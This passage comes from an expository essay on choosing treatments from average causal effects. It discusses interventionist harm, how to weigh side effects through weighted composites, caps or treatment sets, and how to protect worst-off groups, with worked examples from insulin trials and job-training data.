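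He separates hypothetical questions from counterfactual ones. Someone with a headache can ask how long it would last with aspirin and how long without. Both questions are hypothetical because the future is still open. Once the person has taken the aspirin, it is counterfactual to ask how long the headache would have lasted without it, because the question contradicts a known fact.

Dawid (2020) argues in *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality* that a person deciding whether to take aspirin for a headache needs to consider only hypothetical questions about what would happen under each choice. The person needs a probability distribution for the headache's length with aspirin, another for its length without, and a loss function that measures how bad each length would be. The better action is the one with the smaller expected loss. Whatever the loss function, this calculation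 doesn't depend on how the two lengths are related.

The theory of potential outcomes also assumes that both lengths exist as a pair before the person decides. According to Dawid and Senn, this makes sense only if the present state of the world completely determines the future. Even then, they see no easy way to account for a doctor's free choice or for events that affect the patient after treatment. If the world is deterministic, doctors still lack the information to predict each patient's response, so their forecasts remain probabilities.

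This objection is more open to dispute than the proof. Watson and Beckers' earlier result on irreducible chance means that assigning probabilities to the pair doesn't require a fixed future, but it doesn't establish that the pair exists.

Some users of potential outcomes partly agree with Dawid. Richardson and Robins, in *Potential Outcome and Decision Theoretic Foundations for Statistical Causality* (2023), restate his theory in an essentially equivalent form that connects it to potential outcomes. They criticise the usual assumption in Pearl's causal models that the unrecorded influences on different variables are independent, because nobody can test it and it lets analysts calculate quantities that no randomised experiment on the recorded variables could reveal. The CATE avoids this problem because, unlike individual harm, it does not depend on how Y(1) and Y(0) are related in the same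 person.

### Interventionist harm

Doctors who set individual harm aside still need a meaning for "do no harm". Sarvet and Stensrud offer interventionist harm, which occurs when a patient with characteristics x receives treatment although

E[U(1) | X = x] < E[U(0) | X = x],

where U(a) is the patient's utility under action a. Here x stands for the patient's relevant features, roughly the most detailed set of measured characteristics for which the doctor knows whether treatment helps or hurts on average.

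Whether a prescription causes interventionist harm depends on what the doctor knows. The drug described earlier adds a year of life for most patients but takes a year from carriers of an untested gene. A doctor who unknowingly gives it to a carrier causes individual harm but no interventionist harm. If the doctor has the carrier's test result and knows what it means, the same prescription causes interventionist harm.

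The CATE rule avoids interventionist harm by construction, provided that the outcome measures utility and the estimates are right. Because this follows from how interventionist harm is defined, the definition needs independent support, which Sarvet and Stensrud look for in medical ethics. They cite the bioethicists Beauchamp and Childress, who tie the duty not to harm to a standard of due care when outcomes are uncertain. Doctors often accept a new treatment because trials found it no worse on average than the old one. A doctor who prescribes it meets the standard, even though some patients may do worse on it than they would have on the old one. This is a good reason not to equate the Hippocratic principle with avoiding individual harm, although it doesn't show that individual harm is morally irrelevant.

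Their legal argument is weaker. In American malpractice cases, courts consider whether an injury would have happened "but for" the doctor's action, which sounds like a question about individual harm. Sarvet and Stensrud reply that if courts demand certainty, the question is whether such patients were sure to die with treatment and sure to survive without it, and both can be determined from ordinary survival rates. If a court accepts less than certainty, survival rates are generally not enough, because the answer then depends on the joint distribution of outcomes with and without treatment.

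Mueller and Pearl objected that only a counterfactual analysis could detect certain harmful treatments. Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, answer with a theorem about combining a trial with ordinary medical records of comparable patients. The records show which treatment patients choose when free to choose, so the two sources together give separate average effects for people inclined to take the treatment and people inclined to refuse it. The combined data prove that some individual harm occurs exactly when they show that treatment worsens the expected outcome in at least one of these groups. The interventionist analysis therefore detects the harm and identifies a group that doctors should not treat.

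But a treatment may still cause harm that the data can't prove. In the 49% and 21% example, the trial results alone are compatible with any harm rate from zero to 21%. Dawid and Senn also doubt that trial participants and other patients are ever similar enough for their data to be combined in this way.

### Side effects in the utility function

The proof doesn't require the outcome to be a single medical event. Dawid allows the loss to depend on the action as well as the result, as when someone decides whether to carry an umbrella. The umbrella doesn't affect the rain but does affect whether the person gets wet. Utility can also combine several results of one treatment.

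Suppose that 70 in 100 patients survive with a chemotherapy, 30 of them with lasting heart damage, and that 55 survive without it, all with healthy hearts. The CATE on survival alone is 15 percentage points, so maximising it means giving the chemotherapy. Suppose also that a patient scores healthy survival as 1, death as 0 and survival with a damaged heart as 0.4. Expected utility is 0.40 + 0.30 × 0.4 = 0.52 with the chemotherapy and 0.55 without it, so this patient should decline. A patient who scores survival with heart damage above 0.5 should accept. A trial that records heart damage supplies every number except the patient's score, and the calculation doesn't require knowing what would have happened to a particular patient under the other option.

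A utility function can also reflect caution about early death. If one treatment gives five years of life for certain and another gives either one year or ten with equal chance, the second has the higher average, 5.5 years. But if a patient values the first few years much more than later ones, the certain five years may have the higher expected utility.

On this view, the kidney model described earlier did not account for the side effects of steroids because its developers chose too narrow an endpoint. They could keep the rule and change what it maximises.

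Trial data may be enough to choose a treatment even when the utility assigns values to the four types of patient. Sarvet and Stensrud give the condition, which other researchers call "gain equality". The survival rates under the two options determine the best choice if the gain in utility from treating a patient whom treatment saves, plus the gain from treating one whom it kills, equals the gain from treating one who survives either way plus the gain from treating one who dies either way. Scoring +1 for a patient saved, −1 for a patient killed and 0 for the others meets the condition. It still holds if side effects subtract the same amount from all four scores. Changing the −1 to −2 breaks it. The two sides therefore disagree when killing a patient counts as worse than failing to save one.

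### What the defence does not cover

The proof takes the outcome as given. If the outcome is tumour size, the proof shows only that the rule shrinks tumours as much as possible. *The Concept of Harm in Medical Ethics* warns that benefits can seem to outweigh harms because nobody has recognised some of the harms. Decision theory can account for a side effect once somebody names it and gives it a weight, but it doesn't specify which side effects to include or how much weight to give them.

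The proof also assumes that the doctor knows the true chances of recovery. Dawid and Senn acknowledge that this is unlikely, since trial participants rarely resemble the patient in the clinic. They cite TARGET, a trial in osteoarthritis that compared the drug lumiracoxib with naproxen at some centres and with ibuprofen at others, under nearly identical protocols. The patients in the two parts differed in important ways from the start, and even those taking lumiracoxib had different results in each part.

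They answer that treating one patient requires knowing only the sign of the CATE, which may carry over from the trial even if its size doesn't. That is plausible for an effect of 28 points, but much less so for an effect near zero, where a small difference between populations can reverse the sign. Allocating scarce doses also requires the order of the effects to carry over. If the estimates are wrong, the guarantee of the most recoveries no longer holds.

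Some people also believe that the cause of a death matters as well as the number of deaths. A utility function can partly reflect this view, because doctors can often record the cause. In the example from Richens and colleagues, someone who considers the twenty allergic deaths under treatment 2 worse than deaths from the disease can give them a lower score, and the rule will then select treatment 1. But the lower score applies to all twenty, because no utility based on observable results can separate the ten patients who would have lived from the ten whom the disease would have killed anyway. Someone who objects specifically to the deaths of those who would have lived can accept the proof that the rule maximises recoveries and still reject the rule, because they deny that recoveries are all that counts.

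## The case for adding side effects to the objective

Some critics of the CATE rule accept its use of averages but object that doctors and platforms maximise too narrow an outcome. They want analysts to estimate side effects as well as benefits for each kind of person, and to trade the two off openly. Fuentes-Vicente, Even and colleagues (2026) note in *Policy learning under constraint* that surprisingly few methods for choosing treatments deal with adverse events explicitly.

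Including adverse events in the objective requires a second CATE. Let b(x) be the effect of treatment on the main outcome among people with characteristics x, and r(x) its effect on their chance of an adverse event. If 12% of treated patients and 4% of untreated patients with characteristics x have a serious bleed, r(x) is 8 percentage points. We can estimate r from a trial that records bleeds in both arms, just as we estimate b, without knowing whether a particular patient would have bled without the drug.

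Imagine a drug for three equally large groups of patients:

| | Gain in recoveries (points) | Extra adverse events (points) | Gain per extra adverse event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group one | 10 | 8 | 1.25 |
| Group two | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| Group three | 4 | 0.5 | 8 |

The drug helps every group on average, so a doctor who follows the CATE rule treats everybody. Recoveries then rise by an average of 6.67 points and adverse events by 3.17. Group one contributes half of the gain and more than four fifths of the adverse events.

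### A weighted composite

The most direct way to use both effects is to combine them in one score. The analyst lists the outcomes that matter, gives each a weight on a common scale, computes the score of every patient in the trial and estimates the CATE on that score. If the score is recovery minus w times the adverse event, its CATE is

b(x) − w r(x),

because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. The analyst can therefore also estimate b and r separately and combine them afterwards, which lets a doctor change the weight without fitting the model again.

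If an adverse event is as bad as a missed recovery, w is 1 and the net effects in the three groups are 2, 5 and 3.5, so everyone should get the drug. If an adverse event is twice as bad, the net effects are −6, 4 and 3, and group one should not get the drug. Any weight between 1.25 and 6 leads to this policy, so people can disagree a good deal about the weight and still agree on whom to treat.

The analyst can score each combination of outcomes separately instead of using a weighted sum. The chemotherapy patient described earlier, for example, gave survival with a damaged heart a score of 0.4. To average such scores, the analyst needs to know how often survival and heart damage occur together in treated patients. A trial shows this, since both happen to the same person under the same treatment.

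*Learning Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimens Subject to Stagewise Risk Controls* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) raises two objections to composites: the weights are often subjective, and the resulting policy does not keep adverse events below any particular level. The example supports the second objection, since with a weight of 1 the doctor accepts 8 extra adverse events per hundred patients in group one. This is a defect only if the level matters in itself, for instance because a regulator has set a limit. Someone who believes that a recovery is worth an adverse event should accept the result.

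### A cap on average adverse events

A doctor or regulator who has a limit on side effects in mind can maximise the benefit subject to that limit. *Learning Optimal Personalized Treatment Rules in Consideration of Benefit and Risk* (Wang, Fu and Zeng, 2018) developed this approach for patients choosing between insulin treatments.

Let d(x) again be the share of people with characteristics x who get the drug. Compared with treating nobody, the average gain is E[d(X) b(X)] and the average increase in adverse events is E[d(X) r(X)]. The task is to make the gain as large as possible while the increase stays at or below a cap α. Suppose that every adverse event carries a price λ, measured in units of benefit. The gain after paying this price is

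E[d(X) b(X)] − λ E[d(X) r(X)] = E[d(X) (b(X) − λ r(X))].

As in the proof for the CATE rule, this total is largest when d(x) is 1 wherever b(x) − λ r(x) is positive and 0 wherever it is negative. In other words, the doctor should treat when

b(x) > λ r(x),

that is, when the benefit effect exceeds the price times the risk effect. Where the two sides are equal, treating any fraction of the patients gives the same total.

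The analyst raises the penalty per adverse event from zero until adverse events fall to the cap, if necessary treating only a fraction of the patients for whom the benefit of treatment equals the penalty for the adverse events it adds. No other policy within the cap can produce a larger gain. The chosen policy maximises the gain minus the total penalty, so any policy with a larger gain must cause more adverse events and therefore exceed the cap. If the CATE rule already meets the cap, the penalty stays at zero and the policy doesn't change.

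In *Statistical Learning Methods for Optimizing Personalized Treatments*, Wang compares this result to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which statisticians use to find the test most likely to detect a real effect at a given rate of false alarms. Scauda and colleagues rely on the same lemma to rank groups under a limited budget. In Wang's problem, adverse events take the place of money, but while a treatment always costs money, it may make some patients safer. Under Wang's rule, patients should always get a treatment that is both more effective and safer for them, however much weight is given to adverse events, and should never get one that is both less effective and riskier.

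Suppose that the cap in the three-group example is an average of 1 extra adverse event per hundred patients. With three equal groups, the rates in the groups may then add up to 3. The doctor starts with the groups that gain most per adverse event. Treating all of group three uses 0.5 and treating all of group two uses 1, which leaves 1.5. Treating all of group one would use 8, so the doctor can treat 1.5/8, or 18.75%, of its members. The average gain is

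(4 + 6 + 0.1875 × 10) / 3 = 3.96 points.

The cutoff ratio of benefit to risk is 1.25, which is group one's ratio. If the doctor had instead started with the group with the largest CATE, treating just 37.5% of group one would have used up the whole allowance. Nobody else would have got the drug, and the average gain would have been 1.25 points.

Treating 18.75% of a group means choosing patients by lot, which few doctors would want to defend to the patients who aren't chosen. If the doctor treats only groups two and three, the gain is 3.33 points and adverse events stay at 0.5, half the cap. When analysts record many characteristics, few patients have exactly the same ratio of benefit to risk, so few are on the borderline and the lottery may hardly matter in practice.

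Analysts also have to estimate the two effects, and an error in either can lead them to choose a policy that exceeds the cap. To guard against this, Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues fit candidate policies for a range of penalties on adverse events, using two thirds of the data, and check them on the remaining third. A candidate passes only if the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for its extra adverse events is within the cap. Among those that pass, the method picks the policy with the highest lower bound on the benefit. If none passes, the method defaults to treating nobody. The researchers don't adjust the intervals for the number of candidates, so the chance of picking a policy that exceeds the cap may be higher than 95% intervals suggest. They tested the method on synthetic datasets of 3,000 to 18,000 patients with known true effects.

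### Insulin for type 2 diabetes

The DURABLE trial provides a test on real patients. It enrolled people with type 2 diabetes whose blood sugar stayed too high on tablets and randomly assigned them to insulin glargine once a day or an insulin lispro mix twice a day. The lispro mix lowered HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar, more than glargine did. It also caused more hypoglycaemia, or low blood sugar, which in severe cases can lead to coma or death.

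Wang reports an analysis of 1,945 of these patients. The benefit was the fall in HbA1c over 24 weeks, and the risk was the number of hypoglycaemic episodes per day. The analysts used 300 patients to learn a rule that could use 18 characteristics, such as weight and fasting blood sugar. They tested it on the other 1,645 and repeated this 100 times with different splits.

Without a cap on episodes, the test patients' HbA1c fell by an average of 1.736 points, and they had 0.0714 episodes a day. With a cap of 0.065 a day, HbA1c fell by 1.703 points, and they had 0.0650 episodes a day. The cap prevented 9% of the episodes and reduced the benefit by 2%. Over a year, each patient would have about 24 episodes instead of 26, and an HbA1c only 0.03 points higher. Many patients would probably accept that exchange.

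These figures come from a method that searches directly for the best rule within the cap. A second method estimated b and r by regression and then applied the pricing formula. Its rule came close to the cap of 0.065 in the 300 training patients but resulted in 0.0692 episodes a day in the test patients, well above the cap. Under the strictest cap, 0.063, even the direct method slightly exceeded the limit in new patients, with 0.0640. Anyone who needs to stay below a limit should therefore set the cap somewhat lower than that limit.

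Liu and colleagues extended the analysis to the second phase of the trial, in which patients whose HbA1c had not fallen below 7% were switched at random to more intensive insulin treatments. They had data on 1,360 patients and could set a separate cap for each phase. Without caps, their method recommended that all patients start on the lispro mix. With a cap on the first phase alone, it recommended this for about half of them. On the study's scales, first-phase risk fell from 1.040 to 0.922 (11%), and total benefit fell from 1.713 to 1.620 (5%).

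The cap mainly changed the advice for patients in worse health. The method recommended the lispro mix to 62.7% of patients with a starting HbA1c between 7 and 8, but to 46.3% of those between 9 and 10. Liu and colleagues consider this sensible because the lispro mix is the more intense treatment and would cause more hypoglycaemia in less healthy patients. But patients with very high blood sugar may have the most to gain from lowering it, and the analysis gives a one-point fall the same weight whether a patient starts at 7.5 or at 9.5.

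The researchers measured risk using the logarithm of each patient's count of hypoglycaemic episodes, because some counts were extremely large. As a result, an increase from 20 episodes to 40 adds far less than twenty times as much risk as an increase from one to two. This keeps a few patients from dominating the estimates, but those patients have the most hypoglycaemia.

### Returning a set of treatments

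When nobody can justify a weight for a composite or a limit for a cap, an analyst can still rule out the treatments that are worse on any reasonable view. Laber, Lizotte and Ferguson (2014), in *Set-valued dynamic treatment regimes for competing outcomes*, consider a single outcome an oversimplification and propose rules that return a set of treatments for each patient. *Individualized treatment regimens under correlated data with multiple outcomes* (2025) describes the treatments in the set as not unfavourable on any of the competing outcomes.

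In the simplest version of this idea, the analyst estimates every treatment's effect on every outcome and drops a treatment if another is at least as good on every outcome and better on at least one. Suppose that drug A adds 10 points to recovery and 8 to adverse events, drug B adds 6 to recovery and 1 to adverse events, and drug C adds 5 to recovery and 3 to adverse events. The analyst drops C because B is more effective and safer. The doctor and patient then choose among A, B and no drug.

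This version often rules out few options. In each of the three groups above, the drug brings both more recoveries and more adverse events than no drug, so the doctor still has to choose between the two for every patient. The analyst can narrow the choice by ignoring differences too small to matter. If an increase of up to 2 points in adverse events is negligible, the drug is the better option in groups two and three, and the doctor has to choose only for group one.

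Agreeing on a range of weights has the same effect. Suppose everyone accepts that an adverse event is between one and four times as bad as a missed recovery. The net effect then lies between 2 and 5 in group two and between 2 and 3.5 in group three, so both groups should get the drug. In group one it lies between −22 and 2, so the decision should depend on each patient's own view of the side effects. The method identifies these patients as the ones to have that conversation with.

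Analysts can also present a range of complete policies, each optimal for a different trade-off between effectiveness and side effects. *Treatment Policy Learning in Multiobjective Settings with Fully Observed Outcomes* does this for patients with urinary tract infections. Its data are unusual because the historical records include test results that show how each treatment would have turned out, though these results arrive too late for the first prescription.

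Sometimes people can rank outcomes without being able to say how much worse one is than another. Duke, Laber and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal treatment strategies for prioritized outcomes*, develop treatment rules for such rankings, which resemble the ordering behind the Win Ratio in cardiology. When outcomes vary continuously, a strict ranking would almost never take the second outcome into account, because two treatments almost never have exactly the same survival rate. Someone therefore has to decide how large a difference in survival is worth a difference in pain, which brings back part of the weighting problem.

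### Side effects in recommendation

Recommender systems can use the same three quantities: a benefit, a cost and an exchange rate between them. Marketers already use them when the cost falls on their own company. Suppose a shop earns 20 dollars from a sale before any discount, and a coupon takes 5 dollars off. Among occasional customers, 10% buy without the coupon and 16% buy with it. Among regular customers, 60% buy without it and 68% buy with it. The uplift is larger for regular customers, at 8 percentage points compared with 6, so a company that ranks customers by CATE sends them the coupon first.

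Cost-aware uplift modelling subtracts what the coupon costs. For each occasional customer, the shop earns an extra 0.06 × 20 = 1.20 dollars and pays 0.16 × 5 = 0.80 in discounts, a net gain of 0.40. For each regular, it earns an extra 1.60 dollars and pays 3.40, mostly to people who would have bought anyway. The shop should therefore send the coupon only to occasional customers. Both terms in this composite objective are in dollars, so there is no need to debate how to weight them. The objective protects the shop's budget, but it would protect customers only if it also included their regret, returns or complaints.

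A platform can also put a limit on a secondary metric. It might maximise clicks while capping the rise in complaints per user, or reject any change that lowers sales by more than 1%. A 1% limit would have ruled out the multi-channel promotions mentioned earlier, which raised the number of orders but lowered the total value of goods sold by 2.6%. Liu and colleagues suggest using their method for online promotions, where a shop wants to make customers more willing to buy at a tolerable loss of revenue. The method still performed well in their simulation of four rounds of promotions.

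How a platform checks such a limit matters as much as the limit. Suppose it will tolerate a fall of 1% in the number of satisfied users, and a small test estimates a fall of 0.5%, give or take 2%. A team that rejects a change only if the fall is statistically significant will approve this one, and the smaller the test, the more likely the team is to approve a harmful change. If the team follows Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues and requires the whole confidence interval to stay within the limit, it will reject the change or run a larger test.

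The third option is to replace clicks with a measure closer to what users want in the long run, such as their satisfaction after six months. A company cannot wait six months to judge every change, but its analysts can use past data to predict later satisfaction from behaviour in the first week, then choose the change with the highest prediction. This works if the change affects satisfaction only through the behaviour they recorded and if the old relationship still holds, but both conditions can fail together. If users who watched more videos used to be happier because they had found good ones, the model will predict high satisfaction for a feed that keeps people watching by autoplaying the next video.

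### Who sets the weights

Supporters of this approach can answer the charge of subjectivity by letting the patient set the weight, as in the chemotherapy example. The analyst supplies b and r for people with the patient's characteristics, and the patient says how bad the adverse event would be. Two members of group one may then justifiably get different treatments because they judge the event differently. An automated system can do this only if someone asks patients for their judgment.

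A cap on adverse events implies a weight for them without stating it. With a cap of 1 in the three-group example, an adverse event counts as much as 1.25 recoveries. With a cap of 0.4, the doctor treats all of group three, 70% of group two and nobody in group one, and an adverse event counts as much as 6 recoveries. A committee might regard the two caps as fairly similar degrees of caution without noticing that the lower one makes the weight almost five times as large. It could avoid this mistake by calculating the weight before it adopts a cap.

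Liu and colleagues set the caps in the insulin studies at the average risk in each phase of the trial and at a value close to the risk that their method produced without a cap. Those settings are reasonable for demonstrating a method, but they did not come from patients either, so they don't show how much hypoglycaemia people are willing to accept for better blood sugar.

An average cap also makes one patient's treatment depend on who else attends the clinic. Suppose that group one makes up a tenth of the patients instead of a third, and the other two groups share the rest equally. The same cap of 1 now allows 41% of group one to be treated, although neither those patients nor the drug has changed. This makes sense if adverse events use up a shared resource, such as intensive care beds, but it is hard to justify to an individual patient, who gains nothing from other patients' safety. For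 decisions about individual patients, a weight is better than a cap because it leads to the same decision for the same patient in every clinic.

### Rare and unrecorded harms

The approach works best for side effects that are common and well recorded, as hypoglycaemia was in the insulin trial. Suppose a drug doubles the risk of a fatal reaction from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. A trial with 5,000 patients in each arm would have, on average, five deaths from this reaction without the drug and ten with it. Even if exactly these numbers occurred, the 95% confidence interval for the change in risk would run from a decrease of 0.5 per 1,000 to an increase of 2.5 per 1,000.

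Giving side effects a heavy weight multiplies this uncertainty. If the drug raises recoveries by 5 points and a death is a hundred times as bad as a missed recovery, the net effect after counting deaths could be anywhere from a gain of 10 points to a loss of 20. Estimates for smaller groups would be less certain still. Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues acknowledge that trials are usually too small for this and designed their method to use ordinary medical records. Records cover more patients, but they bring back unmeasured confounding and omit side effects that patients never report. An analyst who treats a missing report as the absence of a side effect will underestimate r.

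*Statistical Methods for Establishing Personalized Treatment Rules in Oncology* (Ma, Hobbs and Stingo, 2015) suggests that a doctor might require an increase of at least 10 percentage points in the response rate before prescribing a therapy whose long-term safety is not yet established. This margin allows for unmeasured harms and is sensible when nothing is known about who is at risk, but it can exclude the wrong people when something is known. In the three-group example, a doctor using a 5-point threshold would treat groups one and two but not group three, which has the fewest adverse events.

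Delayed harms cause a different problem for treatments given in stages. Liu and colleagues assume that the risk in each phase depends only on the treatment in that phase. This assumption is plausible for hypoglycaemia, which follows soon after the insulin, but it fails for a drug whose toxicity builds up with every dose. They acknowledge that the caps may not hold in such cases.

### Adverse events are averages too

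Adding a side effect to the objective corrects the omission, but r(x) is still a difference between two averages. Like the CATE on survival, it is a net figure, equal to the share of people in whom treatment causes the adverse event minus the share in whom treatment prevents it.

For many side effects this hardly matters. Chemotherapy can damage the heart, and it is unlikely to prevent heart damage that a patient would have had without it. If treatment never prevents the event, the share protected is zero, and r equals the share of patients whom the drug injures in this way. Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues mention that this condition would justify their own, weaker assumption that treatment does not lower the average risk in any group. Where the stronger condition holds, a cap on average adverse events also caps the number of people who suffer that injury because of the treatment. Those people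 may still be better off overall, since the same drug may have saved their lives.

The condition fails for events that a treatment can both cause and prevent. Aspirin prevents strokes caused by clots and can cause strokes from bleeding. If strokes fall by 2 percentage points, aspirin may have prevented two strokes per hundred patients and caused none, or prevented five and caused three. Recording the two kinds of stroke separately lets an analyst see that bleeding strokes have risen and give them their own weight. But the analyst still can't tell how many of the patients who had a bleeding stroke would otherwise have had a stroke from a clot. A limit on individual harm, such as the one Scauda and colleagues propose, has to account for that uncertainty.

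## The case for looking at the spread of outcomes

Even when side effects are limited, the main outcome is still averaged across patients. *Interactive Q-learning for Probabilities and Quantiles* (2014) points out that a rule that maximises the mean can raise the average by making outcomes more variable, which harms the patients with the worst results. Critics who share this worry think the mean is the wrong summary and want a rule that protects these patients.

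People who favour looking at the spread of outcomes disagree about whether to protect those who end up with the worst outcomes or those whom the treatment harms most. These groups can differ, because a patient who was dying anyway can end up badly off without being harmed by the treatment, and a well-paid worker can lose a lot of income because of a treatment and still earn more than most.

### Outcomes and effects

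Suppose a training course changes the weekly wages of five workers with the same recorded characteristics. The table gives two ways in which it might do so, in dollars:

| Worker | Without the course | With it, if ranks stay the same | With it, if the top earner falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| B | 200 | 300 | 400 |
| C | 300 | 400 | 500 |
| D | 400 | 500 | 600 |
| E | 500 | 600 | 200 |

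In one case everybody gains 100 dollars, and in the other four people gain 200 while worker E loses 300. The average gain is 100 dollars in both cases, and the course produces the same five wages, from 200 to 600. A trial can't tell the cases apart because, as Scauda and colleagues note, randomisation shows the distribution of outcomes under each option but not which outcomes belong to the same person.

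Measures of the spread of outcomes compare the list of wages with the course to the list without it. Any trial that identifies the CATE can supply both lists. The course looks excellent by this comparison, since the lowest wage rises from 100 to 200 and the wage at every other rank rises too. Measures of the spread of effects depend on each worker's own gain or loss, so they need the joint distribution. Kallus (2022) makes the general point in *Treatment Effect Risk* that a treatment can harm some people even if anyone who prefers higher outcomes would choose the outcome distribution with the treatment over the one without it.

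### Protecting the people who end up worst off

Now suppose ten similar workers each earn 1,000 dollars a month. After a different course, eight would earn 1,300 and two would earn 400. The mean rises to 1,120, so the CATE rule recommends the course.

A variance penalty subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean. The variance is zero without the course and 129,600 with it. With a weight of 0.001, the score is about 990 with the course and 1,000 without it, so the analyst rejects the course. But the penalty also lowers a treatment's score for unusually good outcomes. If a drug raises survival from 10% to 50%, the variance of survival rises from 0.09 to 0.25, and a doctor using any weight above 2.5 would withhold the drug.

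A quantile target avoids this problem. The 10% quantile is the highest outcome among the worst-off tenth of people. Here it falls from 1,000 to 400, so the analyst again rejects the course. Xia, Zhang and Kong (2025), in *A sequential classification learning for estimating quantile optimal treatment regimes*, call such rules fairer than mean-based ones when the chosen quantile is low. But the recommendation depends on which quantile the analyst chooses. The 30% quantile rises to 1,300, so an analyst using it would recommend the course even though two workers in ten end up with 400.

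Fan, Qi and Xu (2025), in *Policy Learning with α-Expected Welfare*, deal with this by averaging over everyone below the quantile. If Y(π) is the outcome under policy π and Q_t its t-quantile, the mean outcome of the worst-off share α is

W_α(π) = (1/α) ∫₀^α Q_t(Y(π)) dt.

The worst-off 30% average 1,000 without the course and 700 with it (two workers at 400 and one at 1,300). Setting α to 1 gives the ordinary mean, and as α approaches zero, only the worst outcome counts. Fan and colleagues connect this extreme to the philosopher John Rawls, who held that inequalities should benefit the least advantaged.

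The equality-minded welfare of Kitagawa and Tetenov (2021), which Fan and colleagues compare with their own measure, counts everybody but gives more weight to lower ranks. In its standard version, the weight falls steadily from 2 at the bottom to 0 at the top. The two lowest-paid workers then get 36% of the total weight, and the course scores 0.36 × 400 + 0.64 × 1,300 = 976, which is again below 1,000. Moving money from a richer person to a poorer one always raises this measure if their ranks don't change, but it leaves the worst-off-share measure the same when both people are inside the share or both are outside it.

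An analyst can also keep the mean as the objective and add a floor. Lei and Qu (2026), in *Risk-Aware Quantile Learning for Personalized Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, describe a method by Fang, Wang and Wang (2023) that maximises the expected outcome subject to a condition on the lower tail. A floor of 900 on the 10% quantile would rule out the course.

Lei and Qu's method maximises a quantile of the outcome and can also cap side effects. They cite a large American trial of depression treatment in which 36.8% of patients went into remission at the first step and only 13.0% at the fourth. These figures show that many patients stay ill, but not that a rule aimed at a lower quantile would choose better drugs for them. A quantile target also need not be cautious. For sepsis, Lei and Qu suggest an upper quantile when the goal is a strong short-term recovery.

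### How far this departs from expected utility

Some examples in this literature attribute harm to maximising the mean when the harm has another cause. Fan and colleagues imagine a diabetes drug that helps the low-risk majority and hurts high-risk patients, so a mean-maximising policy prescribes it to most people, including some whom it hurts. But if each patient's risk is recorded and the policy is allowed to use it, the CATE rule withholds the drug from high-risk patients. The harm in this example arises only if the policy is too simple to separate the two groups or the risk was not recorded.

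When the policy may use the characteristics freely, Fan and colleagues prove that the best rule for the worst-off share has a familiar form. For some cutoff η, it treats when

E[min(Y(1), η) − min(Y(0), η) | X = x] > 0.

This is the CATE rule applied to an outcome capped at η. With a cap of 1,000, the ten workers' capped earnings average 880 with the course and 1,000 without it. A defender of expected utility could reach the same decision by saying that earnings above 1,000 add nothing to a person's welfare.

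The difference is that η depends on everybody else. Suppose the ten workers belong to a population in which half the people earn 300 whatever happens. The worst-off 30% are then all in that half, so the objective is the same with or without the course. Fan and colleagues recommend breaking such ties by the mean, which favours the course. The same two workers still drop to 400, but the rule no longer protects them because half the population is poorer.

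*Policy Learning with Distributional Welfare* (Cui and Han, 2023) reports that Leqi and Kennedy (2021) raised this objection to quantile targets and proposed comparing quantiles within each group instead. *Robust and Agnostic Learning of Conditional Distributional Treatment Effects* (2022) recommends such comparisons for finding treatments that make very poor outcomes more likely even though their average effect is good or neutral. These comparisons still need only the two outcome distributions. Cui and Han reply that the person at the 10% quantile with treatment may not be the person at the 10% quantile without it, so the difference between the two quantiles may not be any one person's gain or loss.

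Whether that matters depends on whose point of view the rule should reflect. Kallus cites the econometricians Imbens and Wooldridge, who hold that policymakers should choose according to their preferences over the two outcome distributions. He objects that this treats the policymaker as choosing between lotteries, when the concern is for the individuals who win or lose.

### What protecting the bottom quarter costs

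Fan and colleagues applied their method to an American experiment under the Job Training Partnership Act, which made a random two thirds of applicants eligible for training and job-search help. The data cover 9,223 people and their earnings over 30 months. The rules could use years of education and previous earnings. Estimated average earnings, in dollars, were:

| Policy | Bottom quarter | All applicants |
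|---|---|---|
| Offer training to nobody | 377 | 15,241 |
| Maximise the mean of the bottom quarter | 531 | 15,773 |
| Maximise the mean of the bottom 30% | 525 | 16,093 |
| Maximise the overall mean | 453 | 16,673 |

Fan and colleagues stress that choosing the mean-maximising rule costs the bottom quarter 14.6% of what they could have earned, while choosing the bottom-quarter rule costs the whole population only 5.4%. They conclude that policymakers who want more equality should aim at the bottom 25% or 30%.

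The exchange looks much worse in dollars. For every hundred applicants, the bottom-quarter rule brings the lowest 25 earners about 1,950 dollars more in total and the other 75 about 92,000 less. The average gain from training falls by nearly two thirds, from 1,432 dollars to 532. Someone could still accept this if they judged that money matters enormously more to people earning almost nothing, but the percentages don't show how strong that judgement has to be. Aiming at the bottom 30% keeps most of the benefit to the bottom quarter at about two thirds of the cost.

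The benefit is also uncertain. The estimates for the bottom quarter, 531 and 453, have standard errors of 47 and 41. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) reports that large samples help with equality-minded welfare as quickly as with the mean. But Fan and colleagues note that estimates for a small share at the bottom are less stable because they use only that share of the data.

### Protecting the people who lose most

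Let Δ = Y(1) − Y(0) be a person's own effect. Kallus measures the risk of a treatment by the average effect among the worst-affected share α. When effects vary continuously, this is

E[Δ | Δ ≤ q_α],

where q_α is the α-quantile of the effects. For the five workers in the first example, the average effect on the worst-affected fifth is a gain of 100 dollars if ranks stay the same and a loss of 300 if worker E falls. The CATE rule recommends the course in both cases. An analyst who refuses any treatment with a negative effect on the worst-affected fifth would reject it in the second.

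The measure can vary widely depending on the joint distribution of outcomes under the two options. Kallus gives an example in which outcomes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 under each option, and treatment raises the mean by 0.5. The trial data are the same however each person's two outcomes are related. If the two are perfectly correlated, everybody gains 0.5. If they are unrelated, the worst-affected tenth lose about 2 on average, and if they are perfectly opposed, that tenth lose about 3.

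Cui and Han use a quantile of the effects instead of an average. Their rule treats a group when

Q_τ(Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x) ≥ 0.

With τ at 0.25 and continuously varying outcomes, this means treating only if at most a quarter of the group would lose. With τ at 0.5, it amounts to a majority vote among the people affected. In the earlier example of an intervention that takes 20 dollars from ninety people and gives 1,000 to each of ten, the median effect is a loss of 20, so following the median rule means not treating, while following the CATE rule means treating. But the median rule can also lead to treatment when it shouldn't, as when 51 people gain a dollar and 49 lose a thousand. Kallus's measure takes the size of the losses into account.

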